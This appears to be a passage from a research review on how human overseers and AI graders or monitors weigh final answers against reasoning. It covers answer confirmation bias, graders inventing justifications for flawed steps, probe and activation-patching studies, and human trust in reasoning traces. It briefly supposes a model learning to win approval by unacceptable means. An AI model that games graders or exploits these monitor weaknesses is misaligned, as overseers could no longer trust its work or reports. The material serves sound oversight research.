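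The missing-premise items create a further difficulty because they have no answer without the deleted fact, so a grader who tries to solve one will discover the flaw. Solving any of the other VAIR items only confirms that the answer is right.

The experiment also has no solutions with sound reasoning and a wrong answer, such as ones that miscopy the result in the last line. Without them, it is unclear whether these graders would have marked down good reasoning because of a wrong answer.

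The participants may not even have known which answers were right. They had no answer key, they solved only 81% of comparable problems, and they spent less time grading a solution than solving a problem. Some of them therefore couldn't judge a solution by whether its answer was right. An overseer who already knows that the answer is right is more like someone reading a syllogism with a believable conclusion, and might be swayed much more.

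The problems were also easy enough to follow step by step. When a derivation is too hard to follow, the answer may be the only cue the overseer can interpret.

Finally, participants had to look for flaws to apply the definition of the top grade, and they earned a bonus for finding them. Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft (2011), in *When Wrong Answers Receive Top Grades*, asked 202 educators and scientists to grade students' work on simple fractions without such guidance. One student wrote that 16/64 equals 1/4 and showed no working. Another got the same answer by crossing out the two 6s, a method that works here only by luck. Over 77% gave full marks to the first student, and 32% gave them to the second.

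The visible bad method reduced the share of graders who gave full marks by about 45 percentage points, so these graders also paid attention to the process without being told to. But almost a third ignored the bad method, and their written comments suggest that many did so on purpose. Some said that a right answer was enough. Others gave the student the benefit of the doubt, or thought it unfair to punish a student for showing a method that the first student might also have used. More than 20% gave the student no marks. Clear instructions would reduce this disagreement, but they would also hide how overseers grade without them.

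### How AI graders compare

Sun and colleagues gave the full set of items to nine reasoning models, language models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems. Each also correctly graded at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. But on the VAIR items, grading accuracy fell to 25.2% for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and 51.6% for GPT-5. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%.

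The same subtraction as before gives the effects of breaking the reasoning and of having a right answer. The ranges for the models allow for any control score from the lowest score among the nine models to 100%.

| Grader | VAIR items called flawless | Effect of breaking the reasoning | Effect of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25.5% | 58 points | 6 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.6% | 74 to 83 points | 14 to 17 points |
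| GPT-5 | 48.4% | 42 to 52 points | 46 to 48 points |
| o1 | 74.8% | 16 to 25 points | 72 to 75 points |

Of the graders, o1, an AI system, best fits the worry about outcome dominance. The answer and the reasoning influenced GPT-5's verdicts about equally. Claude Fable 5 caught more of the broken solutions than people did, but the answer affected its verdicts more, because it almost never approved a solution with a wrong answer. The comparison somewhat favors people, since they graded only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones and did worse on them.

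The models detected most of the circular arguments. Many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing. Shuffling and deletion are artificial flaws, so the models' leniency could come partly from treating them as matters of presentation.

The answer also affects AI graders when the errors arise naturally during problem solving. Imran and Bulathwela tested Gemini 3 Flash on competition mathematics solutions that a language model had written and people had labelled for reasoning errors. It detected 93.5% of the flawed solutions when the answer was wrong and 83% when it was right. This gap of about 10 points is smaller than the answer effects for the models in the table.

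### Evidence that AI graders confirm the answer

Sun and colleagues attribute these failures to what they call answer confirmation bias. They argue that the grading model works out the answer itself, finds that it matches the solution's, and becomes more likely to approve the steps. They support this with the models' written reasoning and experiments on their internal activity.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model, classified the graders' written reasoning, or summaries of it where developers withhold the full text. On VAIR items, the graders often solved the problem first and then compared their result with the solution's. For example, on the television problem, GPT-5.4 recomputed every figure, found that each agreed with the solution, called the scrambled order "not ideal", and gave full marks.

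Other graders noticed something odd and invented a justification for it. In the bicycle item, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the solution never refers to the last 15 miles, but concluded that the student must have subtracted them "internally". GPT-6 Astra credited the circular toy-truck solution with an equation that it doesn't contain. The physics instructors similarly filled in the thinking behind an unexplained solution, although they had equations to work from.

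The individual cases are more convincing than the overall classification. When the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand, they agreed with Claude Haiku 5.5 only about three-quarters of the time. Their prompt also told the model that every solution was flawed but reached the right answer, and it defined "solving first" to include skimming over the student's steps. The labels therefore didn't separate solving first from the failure it was meant to explain.

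Sun and colleagues used a technique called activation patching to gather evidence about cause. As a network processes text, each of its layers computes a set of numbers, called activations, for each piece of the text. The researchers took VAIR solutions that small open models had wrongly accepted and made a copy of each with the final answer increased by one. They recorded the activations that the altered answer produced, then ran the model on the original solution again with these activations in place of those for the right answer.

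This changed the verdict from correct to incorrect in 80.5% of cases for Qwen3-0.6B, 52.2% for Qwen3-4B and 55.6% for GPT-oss-20B. Replacing the activations in a single layer had a smaller effect, between 14% and 47%. Only the answer differed in the solution, so it must have caused the change.

But a grader should reject a solution with a wrong answer, so the change is not in itself a bias. In one example, GPT-oss-20B first accepted an empty argument about an algebraic expression. After the replacement, it rejected the argument because a coefficient in the final answer was wrong, but still raised no objection to the reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that these models' verdicts depend on the answer, but not that the right answer had kept them from finding a flaw in the reasoning.

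The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether a solution was sound. GPT-oss-20B rejected only 22.8% of solutions with shuffled steps, but a probe identified 84% of them from its activations. For the larger Qwen3-235B, the figures were 50% and 92.5%. Information about the disorder was present in the network but often did not affect the verdict, which resembles detecting a cue without using it. For missing premises, the probes did little better than the models' own verdicts, which suggests that the models did not detect the omissions.

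In another analysis of GPT-oss-20B, a probe trained on all the groups of solutions did little better than chance on those that the model had wrongly accepted. That is hard to reconcile with its 84% success on solutions with shuffled steps, most of which the model had accepted.

Sun and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training, which mostly rewards reasoning models for reaching right answers and not for checking arguments, but they didn't compare training methods to test this. Process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps, had similar weaknesses on the VAIR items. Developers often label the training data for these models by having a language model continue from each step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A capable model can recover from a bad step, so the step gets a good score.

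### Delegating the grading to a model

When an overseer has such a model grade a solution, the grade looks like evidence about the reasoning, but GPT-5's grades depend about as much on whether the answer is right as on the reasoning. An overseer who combines the grade with their own check of the answer may therefore count the answer's correctness twice. The models in the experiment had no answer key and worked out the answers themselves, so withholding a key would not have prevented this.

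The number of flawed solutions that graders accept also depends on how many the solving model produces. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested several models on 32 questions chosen because a baseline model had answered them correctly only through flawed reasoning. GPT-5 gave 29 right answers, four of them with flawed reasoning, and o4-mini gave 25, 12 of them with flawed reasoning. These rates would be lower on ordinary questions.

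Suppose that 14% of a model's right answers rest on flawed reasoning, as GPT-5's did on that set, and that a grader approves 90.5% of the sound solutions. If the grader missed flaws as often as GPT-5 did on the VAIR items, the share of flawed solutions among those it approved would be

$$\frac{0.14 \times 0.484}{0.14 \times 0.484 + 0.86 \times 0.905} = 0.08$$

At Claude Fable 5's rate, the share would be about 3%. Delegated grading would therefore remove many flawed solutions, and a better grader would remove most of them. These figures assume that graders catch natural errors as often as planted ones.

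They also assume that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the solver's. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes AI graders' tendency to accept flawed solutions. Earlier researchers had found this tendency when models checked their own work or a related model's, and it also appears when a weaker model checks a stronger one. An overseer should therefore be wary of letting a model grade its own family's solutions, and can't assume that a small, cheap grader will be strict enough for a more capable solver.

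A grader's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it can catch flawed reasoning behind a right answer. Imran and Bulathwela studied pupils' answers and found that two small models trained for the task correctly judged at least 94.9% of the sound answers and 98.1% of the wrong ones. But the models caught under 58% of the right answers with flawed reasoning. The pupils gave few such answers, so this failure would hardly affect a grader's overall score. An overseer has to test the grader on a separate set of right answers whose reasoning is known to be flawed.

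Gemini 3 Flash, a stricter grader, caught 84% of the pupils' right answers with flawed reasoning. Because such answers are rare, Imran and Bulathwela estimate that it would raise about four false alarms for each one it caught, so someone would still have to read the flagged solutions. Giving the model more time to think slightly lowered its average accuracy across the three kinds of answer.

The grader's explanation may help a person decide which approvals to check. *C2-Faith* (2026) examined how o4-mini judged reasoning steps that researchers had altered. When the model caught a bad step, it tended to write that the step did not follow or contradicted something earlier. When it missed one, it tended to give general approval, such as "a valid next step". It missed more of the alterations in steps made up of procedural phrases, such as "substitute" or "cancel", than in steps with concrete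 mathematical expressions. An approval that only restates the solution in approving terms is therefore worth checking.

Human review offers less protection against missing steps, because the people in Sun and colleagues' study also did badly on them. Software can do better when an argument can be put into formal logic. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution drew a conclusion that depended on a rule that operational dispensers are controlled, but it didn't cite the rule. The AI judges passed the step, apparently supplying the rule themselves. A formal verifier, a program that accepts only what follows from the stated premises, rejected it.

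## Reading a reasoning trace when the answer cannot be checked

Someone who grades school arithmetic can work out the answer, but overseers of capable models often can't. Suppose a high-school graduate asks a model for the value of

$$I = \int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \frac{x^2 \cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx$$

and the model answers $\pi^2/4 - 2$. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used this problem to study how people judge answers they can't verify. The graduate has little to go on except the reasoning.

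In its trace, the model adds the integral $I$ to its mirror image, in which $-x$ replaces $x$. The function $x^2 \cos x$ is even, meaning that it has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, and the fractions $1/(1+e^x)$ and $1/(1+e^{-x})$ add up to 1. So $2I$ is the integral of $x^2 \cos x$, which standard methods can handle. The model confirms that the function is even, which the method requires. Near the end, the trace refers to verifying the result by direct computation, but no computation follows.

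A reader who asks whether the function is even is using a cue to soundness, while one who is reassured by the mention of verification is responding to a surface feature, which could change without affecting whether the steps support the answer. Length, fluency, layout and a confident tone are also surface features. Because surface features are process cues too, a reader can give the process a lot of weight and still judge it badly.

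Some surface features of a trace may be informative. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), one participant looked for errors where a model kept repeating itself, which could be a sign of difficulty. Others started with the model's plan or with its key assumptions and results. Participants found long traces overwhelming and had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction.

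Most of the experiments below use the correctness of the answer as the criterion and treat the steps as evidence of it. How valid these experiments are depends on how closely sound steps and right answers go together. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested this with models trained on grade-school mathematics. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the right answers came with invalid traces. The researchers trained some models on traces swapped between unrelated problems. These models never produced a valid trace but still answered 82% of familiar kinds of problem correctly. A reader who found every flaw in such traces would still often be wrong about the answer.

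### Persuaded or informed

Palod and colleagues took their problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

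The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw one of the following: the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an explanation of why the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model wrote the explanations and arguments afterwards, so they were not records of how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answers.

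The main measure was false trust, the share of accepted answers that are in fact wrong:

$$\text{False trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that a group rejected is twice its accuracy minus the share of right answers it accepted. For the trace group, this is $2 \times 60.4 - 76.0 = 44.8\%$. The group therefore accepted 55.2% of the wrong answers, and its false trust was

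$$\frac{55.2}{55.2 + 76.0} = 42.1\%$$

The same calculation for every group, with the sensitivity ($d'$) that follows from the two acceptance rates, gives:

| What people saw | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | False trust | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.9% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 44.8% | 42.1% | 0.58 |
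| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 47.9% | 44.6% | 0.32 |
| Explanation in favor | 58.3% | 75.0% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 0.46 |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53.1% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

(Other tables in the article give slightly different figures, including false trust of 47.3% for the answer alone and 41.9% for the trace.)

These levels of false trust are less alarming than they look, because half the answers were wrong and someone who guessed would score 50%. If only a tenth were wrong and the trace group accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, its false trust would be 7.5%. The measure is useful for comparing groups that saw the same mix of answers, but it doesn't predict how often users would be misled in practice.

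In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace with the answer accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but only 2 points more of the wrong ones. In the article's other set of figures, the two groups accepted wrong answers equally often. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. The figures don't support this description, because traces that were merely persuasive would have raised both acceptance rates by similar amounts.

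Reading the traces seems to have made people readier to accept answers in general, as well as better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In signal detection, a reader with a neutral threshold is equally likely to accept a wrong answer and to reject a right one. The threshold was 0.42 below neutral for people who read the traces and 0.18 below for people who saw only the answer.

The sample is too small to show whether the traces help a fair amount or not at all. Even if the verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the trace's effect on accuracy would run from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 17. For the acceptance of wrong answers, it would run from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 16.

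### Feeling that the reasoning helped

Another result from the study suggests that people relied on their impression of the trace. After each verdict, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful, compared with 35.6% when they didn't. Yet their verdicts were less accurate when they found it helpful (55.8%) than when they didn't (66.7%).

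The published percentages imply that participants called the trace helpful for about 62% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. They also imply that this feeling had a correlation of about 0.11 with the answer being right (its ecological validity, in lens-model terms) but about 0.53 with participants' verdicts. People therefore seem to have relied on it far more than its accuracy justified. But they were asked about helpfulness after giving their verdict, so some may have called the trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

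Participants also rated the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace. They were supposed to rate how well the text showed how the model reached its answer, but only the trace came from the model that produced that answer. The clear, tidy justification gave them a stronger sense of understanding than the model's own working did.

How much readers know about a problem may change what they gain from the trace. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. When they said they couldn't, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 58.9% with the trace, and 56.7% with arguments for and against. When they said they knew the solution, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone but 63.6% with the trace. This second comparison rests on few verdicts, but a long, plausible trace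 could make people doubt their own correct solutions.

### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues recommend showing people arguments both for and against an answer. In their regression, people who saw only the explanation in favor had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer, compared with people who saw both sides. People who saw the trace had 1.40 times the odds, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.139), and their overall accuracy was the same as that of people who saw both sides.

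Much of the benefit of the two-sided explanation may come from making people stricter. Compared with the one-sided explanation, it reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points, but also of right answers by 7. Sensitivity rose only from 0.46 to 0.54, while the threshold for accepting an answer rose from 0.44 below neutral to 0.19 below.

The model's arguments against the answer to the integral suggest why. They were warnings that someone might misapply the symmetry rule, forget a factor of one half, or get a sign wrong and arrive at $\pi^2/4 + 2$. The solution contains none of these mistakes. Such warnings could accompany almost any answer, right or wrong, so they can make a reader more cautious without helping to identify the wrong ones. An objection that pointed to a particular step and showed why it failed would be more useful.

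The evidence that two-sided arguments improve accuracy over the answer alone is also weak. The regression gives a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.032), but the article's simple confidence interval for the same difference runs from −2.6 to 17.0 points, which includes zero.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested a similar remedy in a preliminary experiment. They had 192 people answer difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early chat model. People who could only chat with the model answered 69% correctly, while those who also read model-written arguments for both choices answered 73% correctly. The model alone scored 75%, so people would have done at least as well by accepting its answer every time.

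### Deferring to a model that usually knows more

That last comparison matters because deferring to the model is often sensible. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. A reader with no other evidence should accept every answer and will be right 75% of the time.

A reader with the trace group's sensitivity of 0.58 could hardly do better. Even with the best possible threshold, the reader would accept about 95% of the wrong answers and reach an accuracy of 75.3%. Accuracy would rise to 77.7% at a sensitivity of 1 and to 87.3% at a sensitivity of 2. When the evidence is weak, approving nearly everything can therefore be the most accurate strategy, as it can when grading solutions with right answers, but it catches very few of the model's mistakes.

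Recchia and colleagues examined this situation in their main experiment. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each choice. They then read a long answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and gave new probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave final probabilities. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

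GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants who received the research questions got 73% right and the others got 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted all the model's answers. Where GPT-4 was wrong, experts later judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose after they read it and rose again after they did the research, even when the answer was wrong. Many said they had found nothing that contradicted the model. One participant, answering a legal question, wrote "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". But confidence rose less when the model was wrong, so the research gave participants some useful information.

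Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. This is plausible, but no group researched the questions without first seeing the model's answer. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, easily found sources may point to the wrong choice, which would have misled people without this bias too. People moved towards the answers of a model they believed was usually right, but because everyone received the same description of its reliability, the experiment doesn't show how much that belief contributed.

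Recchia and colleagues also offer an explanation for earlier, more encouraging results. They reanalysed conversations from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and accuracy was highest when they exchanged none. Some may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy can make the person and model together more accurate than either alone, even if the person never evaluates the model's reasoning. But harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that people used this strategy.

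### Noticing a flaw and losing trust

An overseer can disagree with the answer to a moral question but has no answer key to check it against. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used such questions to vary the verdict and the reasoning separately. The 800 online participants each saw a picture with a short description of a situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The verdict either matched or contradicted the majority view of the people who had labelled the situations. The reasoning was either sound or had one planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

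Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, and then rated from 1 to 7 whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments:

| Reasoning | Reported an error, usual verdict | Reported an error, contrary verdict | Trust, usual verdict | Trust, contrary verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
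| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

The same people appear to weigh the reasoning differently depending on what they are asked. When they reported errors, a planted flaw made a difference of about 42 points on average, and a contrary verdict about 24. When they rated trust, a flaw lowered the rating by about 0.7 points and a contrary verdict by about 1.8. An experimenter who asked only one of these questions would therefore conclude that the process dominates or that the outcome does, depending on which question it was.

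The two sets of weights don't have to agree, because trust in future judgments is a different criterion from the soundness of one explanation.

Park and colleagues suggest that people examine the reasoning less when they agree with the verdict. A higher threshold for reporting an error would explain the error reports at least as well. People reported fewer errors behind verdicts they were likely to accept, but they were no worse at distinguishing flawed explanations from sound ones. Averaged over the three flaws, their sensitivity was about 1.6 when the verdict was the usual one and 1.1 when it wasn't. The estimate of 1.6 is rough because it depends on the very small number of people who reported an error in a sound explanation.

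Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice, as in the grading of arithmetic solutions. People reported an error in only 39% of explanations with a missing step. Yet missing steps were the most common flaw when Park and colleagues had a language model classify flaws in explanations from six models.

In the same experiment, the researchers also reworded the explanations to sound hesitant ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that") without changing the argument. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hesitant explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while trust hardly changed.

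Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize explanations less. But these percentages seem to include the explanations without a planted flaw, because they average about 46%, while people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed explanations. A confident tone may have made people less willing to report any error, real or not, rather than less able to find real ones. Either way, the tone changed people's verdicts even though it had no bearing on whether an explanation was sound.

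### Length

A longer explanation gives the reader more to check, but it may also seem more thorough. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, showed 24 professionals answers to 15 questions from a standard test of critical thinking. Each answer contained a short analysis by GPT-5 and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of them, the researchers had made the conclusion wrong and left the analysis intact. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and Friedman and colleagues divided them into three groups by length. Their statistical model gives these estimates:

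| Length | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 24.5% |
| Medium | 81.1% | 54.2% |
| Long | 79.5% | 30.7% |

The experiment can't show that length is why medium answers look best. Each question had an answer of only one length, so the questions with medium answers may have been easier. Only seven answers were wrong, an average of two or three per length. The confidence intervals for the rate of rejecting them are wide and overlap: 13% to 42% for short answers, 36% to 71% for medium ones and 17% to 49% for long ones.

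It is more striking that participants accepted about three-quarters of the wrong short answers, a slightly higher share than for the right ones. In these wrong answers, sound analysis leads up to a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. A reader could catch the error without being able to solve the problem, by comparing the last line with the lines above it. Some participants did, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end".

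Friedman and colleagues suggest that people tended to defer to the conclusion. Participants may instead have given the analysis too much credit. They had to say whether the whole response was correct, and someone impressed by a good analysis might have approved it without paying much attention to the conclusion. Participants would give the same verdict whether they had neglected the analysis or the conclusion.

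### Layout

Developers can also present the same reasoning in different ways, for example as a plan followed by its execution or as a series of smaller questions. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats on 50 participants recruited in university classes, using problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. They kept only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats, then planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the traces.

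Participants said which step, if any, was wrong. On a separate problem without planted errors, they rated how far they would rely on each format, from 1 to 5:

| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Right step identified | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 96.2% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step | 91.7% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Several attempts with a majority vote | 93.5% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
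| Plan, then solution | 95.8% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Series of smaller questions | 92.3% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| Reusable template | 96.3% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

The third column covers only cases where a participant blamed a particular step in a flawed trace. Across all formats, participants flagged 94% of the flawed traces and 14% of the sound ones, which is far better than in the other experiments here. They found the right step in 63% of the flawed traces.

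But the design made errors unusually easy to detect. Each participant saw all six versions of the same problem, only some of which had an error. Someone who noticed that one version gave a different figure from the others could flag it without following the reasoning. This would help explain why people often knew something was wrong but blamed the wrong step. The count of flagged traces also includes replies of "I cannot determine".

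The planted errors may also have changed the final answers. Lim and colleagues started from traces with right answers, but they don't say whether they carried each error through to the end. Participants who blamed a step said the error affected the answer 97% of the time, and the study counted this response as the deepest level of checking. Both facts suggest that at least some of the answers changed, so the experiment doesn't test whether people notice broken reasoning behind a right answer.

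A format can feel clear without helping people judge the reasoning better. Participants most often chose the series of smaller questions as the format that made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, and as the best for critical evaluation. Yet it had the highest rate of false alarms, and participants correctly identified the flawed step slightly more often with the plain format. The false alarms are too few to rank the formats reliably, since 20.8% is five of 24 sound traces and 7.7% is two of 26. Participants also located errors more often with the plain format than with the plan, and that difference is unlikely to be chance, although each of the two had only six flawed traces.

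Participants also said they would be more likely to verify a direct answer than any answer with visible reasoning. On a scale where 1 means "definitely verify" and 5 means "would not verify", the direct answer averaged 1.84 and the formats with visible reasoning averaged 2.30 to 2.64. Visible reasoning apparently made people feel less need to check, though they still leaned towards checking.

### Traces rewritten for the reader

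*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) provides the clearest test of presentation by trying to improve it. In the study, a model wrote its reasoning in separate, self-contained steps, each with a stated goal, premises and a partial result. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier steps it depended on, and correct a mistake where it occurred. These traces were about three times as long as ordinary ones.

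Schröppel gave 37 people the rewritten traces and 43 people ordinary ones. Each person judged four solutions to school mathematics problems, two right and two wrong. The experiment therefore tests the effect of presentation on problems that many readers could have solved themselves.

| Measure | Rewritten traces | Ordinary traces |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
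| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |

People found the rewritten traces significantly easier to use and more useful, but did not judge them more accurately. Accuracy was higher with the ordinary traces, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only 13 of the 37 people with rewritten traces recognised a mistake in either of the wrong solutions, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary ones. Both groups rated their trust above 6 out of 7, although half the solutions they had seen were wrong.

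Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of the clearer structure. These readers may also not have needed help following the steps. Knowing that a figure comes from step 2 helps only if the reader then checks whether step 2 is right.

Visible reasoning often affects people's verdicts, so they are not simply neglecting the process. Planted flaws led Park and colleagues' participants to report many more errors, and traces may have helped Palod and colleagues' participants recognise right answers. But tone also changed verdicts, and a well-organised layout made people feel better able to judge without making them more accurate. An overseer who responds to tone or layout is using the process but misjudging it, like the students who gave a physician credit for a useless X-ray. Longer or tidier reasoning could therefore increase confidence without improving judgment.

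## Checking physics derivations with and without the answer

Most of the people who read traces in the experiments above had no trusted answer to check them against. An experimenter can measure what such an answer contributes by showing judges the same derivation with and without it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports an experiment of this kind on hard physics problems, but the judges were eight AI models. People labeled the derivations, with help from other AI models. The experiment therefore measures how well an answer predicts sound reasoning and how AI judges use that answer, but not how human overseers would.

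The problems come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 academic questions chosen to be hard for AI systems. The researchers kept 79 physics questions that need several steps of reasoning and have an exact answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a solution in numbered steps to every one of these questions, for a total of 237 derivations. Nobody planted errors, so all the mistakes are the models' own.

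Each derivation has one label for whether its final answer is right and another for which step, if any, contains the first false statement. Physicists labelled 174 of the derivations, and two language models debated the labels for all 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

### How well the answer predicts sound reasoning

| | No false step | At least one false step |
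|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 |

If a sound derivation is one with no false step, the correlation between a right answer and sound reasoning is

$$\frac{130 \times 83 - 24 \times 0}{\sqrt{154 \times 83 \times 130 \times 107}} = 0.81$$

This is the ecological validity of the outcome cue, and it is high. Consider a rule that ignores the steps and flags a derivation only when its answer is wrong. The rule flags 83 of the 107 flawed derivations and passes all 130 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, is

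$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{83}{107} + \frac{130}{130}\right) = 0.888$$

None of the eight AI judges, called monitors, did as well without the correct answer. The best, Claude Fable 5, had a balanced accuracy of 0.844, and the average was 0.637, where 0.5 is chance. Yet the answer-only rule misses all 24 derivations that have a right answer but a false step.

The central difficulty in deciding how much weight overseers should give to answers is that a weighting can be good on average but useless for the cases that matter, as with the school arithmetic that Imran and Bulathwela studied. Of the 154 derivations with right answers, 24 are flawed, and checking the answer can't separate them from the other 130.

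The average also depends on how often the models are wrong. Here, 24 of the 154 right answers (16%) came with a false step. If a better model answered 95% of such questions correctly and that 16% stayed the same, the validity of the answer would fall to 0.46 and the rule's balanced accuracy to 0.63. A better model might also make fewer false steps, which would offset this. But if wrong answers decline faster than false steps, overseers will have less reason to rely on answers as models improve.

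The 0.81 figure may also be too high. The people and models who produced the labels could see the correct answers, so they may have missed subtle errors in derivations that reached those answers. If they missed as many as they found, the correlation would be 0.66.

### How often right answers come with flawed reasoning

False steps behind right answers become more common as problems get harder. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts looked for the first error in 3,400 mathematics solutions by twelve open models. The share of solutions with right answers that contained an error was 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for competition problems from the MATH collection, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of Olympiad-level problems. Current models would probably do better on the same problems, but people also give them harder ones.

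The definition of a flaw can affect the measured flaw rate more than the difficulty of the problems does. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives each trace a reasoning score and counts anything below 0.8 as flawed. By this standard, 55% of the right answers that three small models gave to grade-school problems had flawed reasoning. Zheng and colleagues took their grade-school problems from the same collection, GSM8K, and found no model with a notably higher error rate than the rest. The gap between 3.5% and 55% is therefore probably due more to the scoring than to the models.

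The physics labels count any false statement as an error. Of the 24 errors in derivations with right answers, 22 did not undermine the argument. In one derivation, for example, the model used the same wrong factor in two places, and the two mistakes cancelled out.

The argument depended on the error in only two cases. One was a question about how a mute on a violin's bridge changes a mathematical model of the instrument. Part of the question was whether the last parameter in a listed group, a resonance frequency, goes up or down. The AI model answered "down", but its justification was that an amplitude, a different parameter, decreases. The answer was right only because the mute's extra mass also lowers the frequency.

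If soundness means that the argument supports its conclusion, the other 22 derivations count as sound. The correlation between a right answer and sound reasoning then rises from 0.81 to 0.98, and a right answer is misleading in only 2 of 154 cases. For ordinary physics derivations by leading models, an overseer who trusted every right answer would rarely accept an argument that doesn't support its conclusion. The problem is therefore less urgent for this kind of work than the 16% figure suggests, although two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

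Weaker models make more serious reasoning errors even when their answers are right. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* sorts 131 such flaws from a small model into six types, and only 15 were errors that had no effect on the answer. In 22 cases, an invalid method gave the right number by coincidence. In 21, the model jumped to a correct result that its earlier steps didn't support.

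Memorised answers may explain many of these jumps. When the researchers made the small model answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems where it had jumped, compared with 63% of the problems where its working had other flaws.

The physics errors were also ordinary mistakes. A model that had learned to get approval by unacceptable means could produce a right answer with a flaw in the step that matters. The rate of two in 154 does not show how often that would happen.

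### Giving the monitors the true answer

The monitors judged each derivation under several conditions. In the answer-blind condition, they saw only the problem and the derivation. In another, they also received the correct answer, were told it was known to be correct, and were warned that a derivation with a false step can still reach the right answer. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 without the answer to 0.796 with it, still below the score of the rule that uses only the answer.

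These are the approximate shares of derivations that the monitors flagged, worked out from the published averages:

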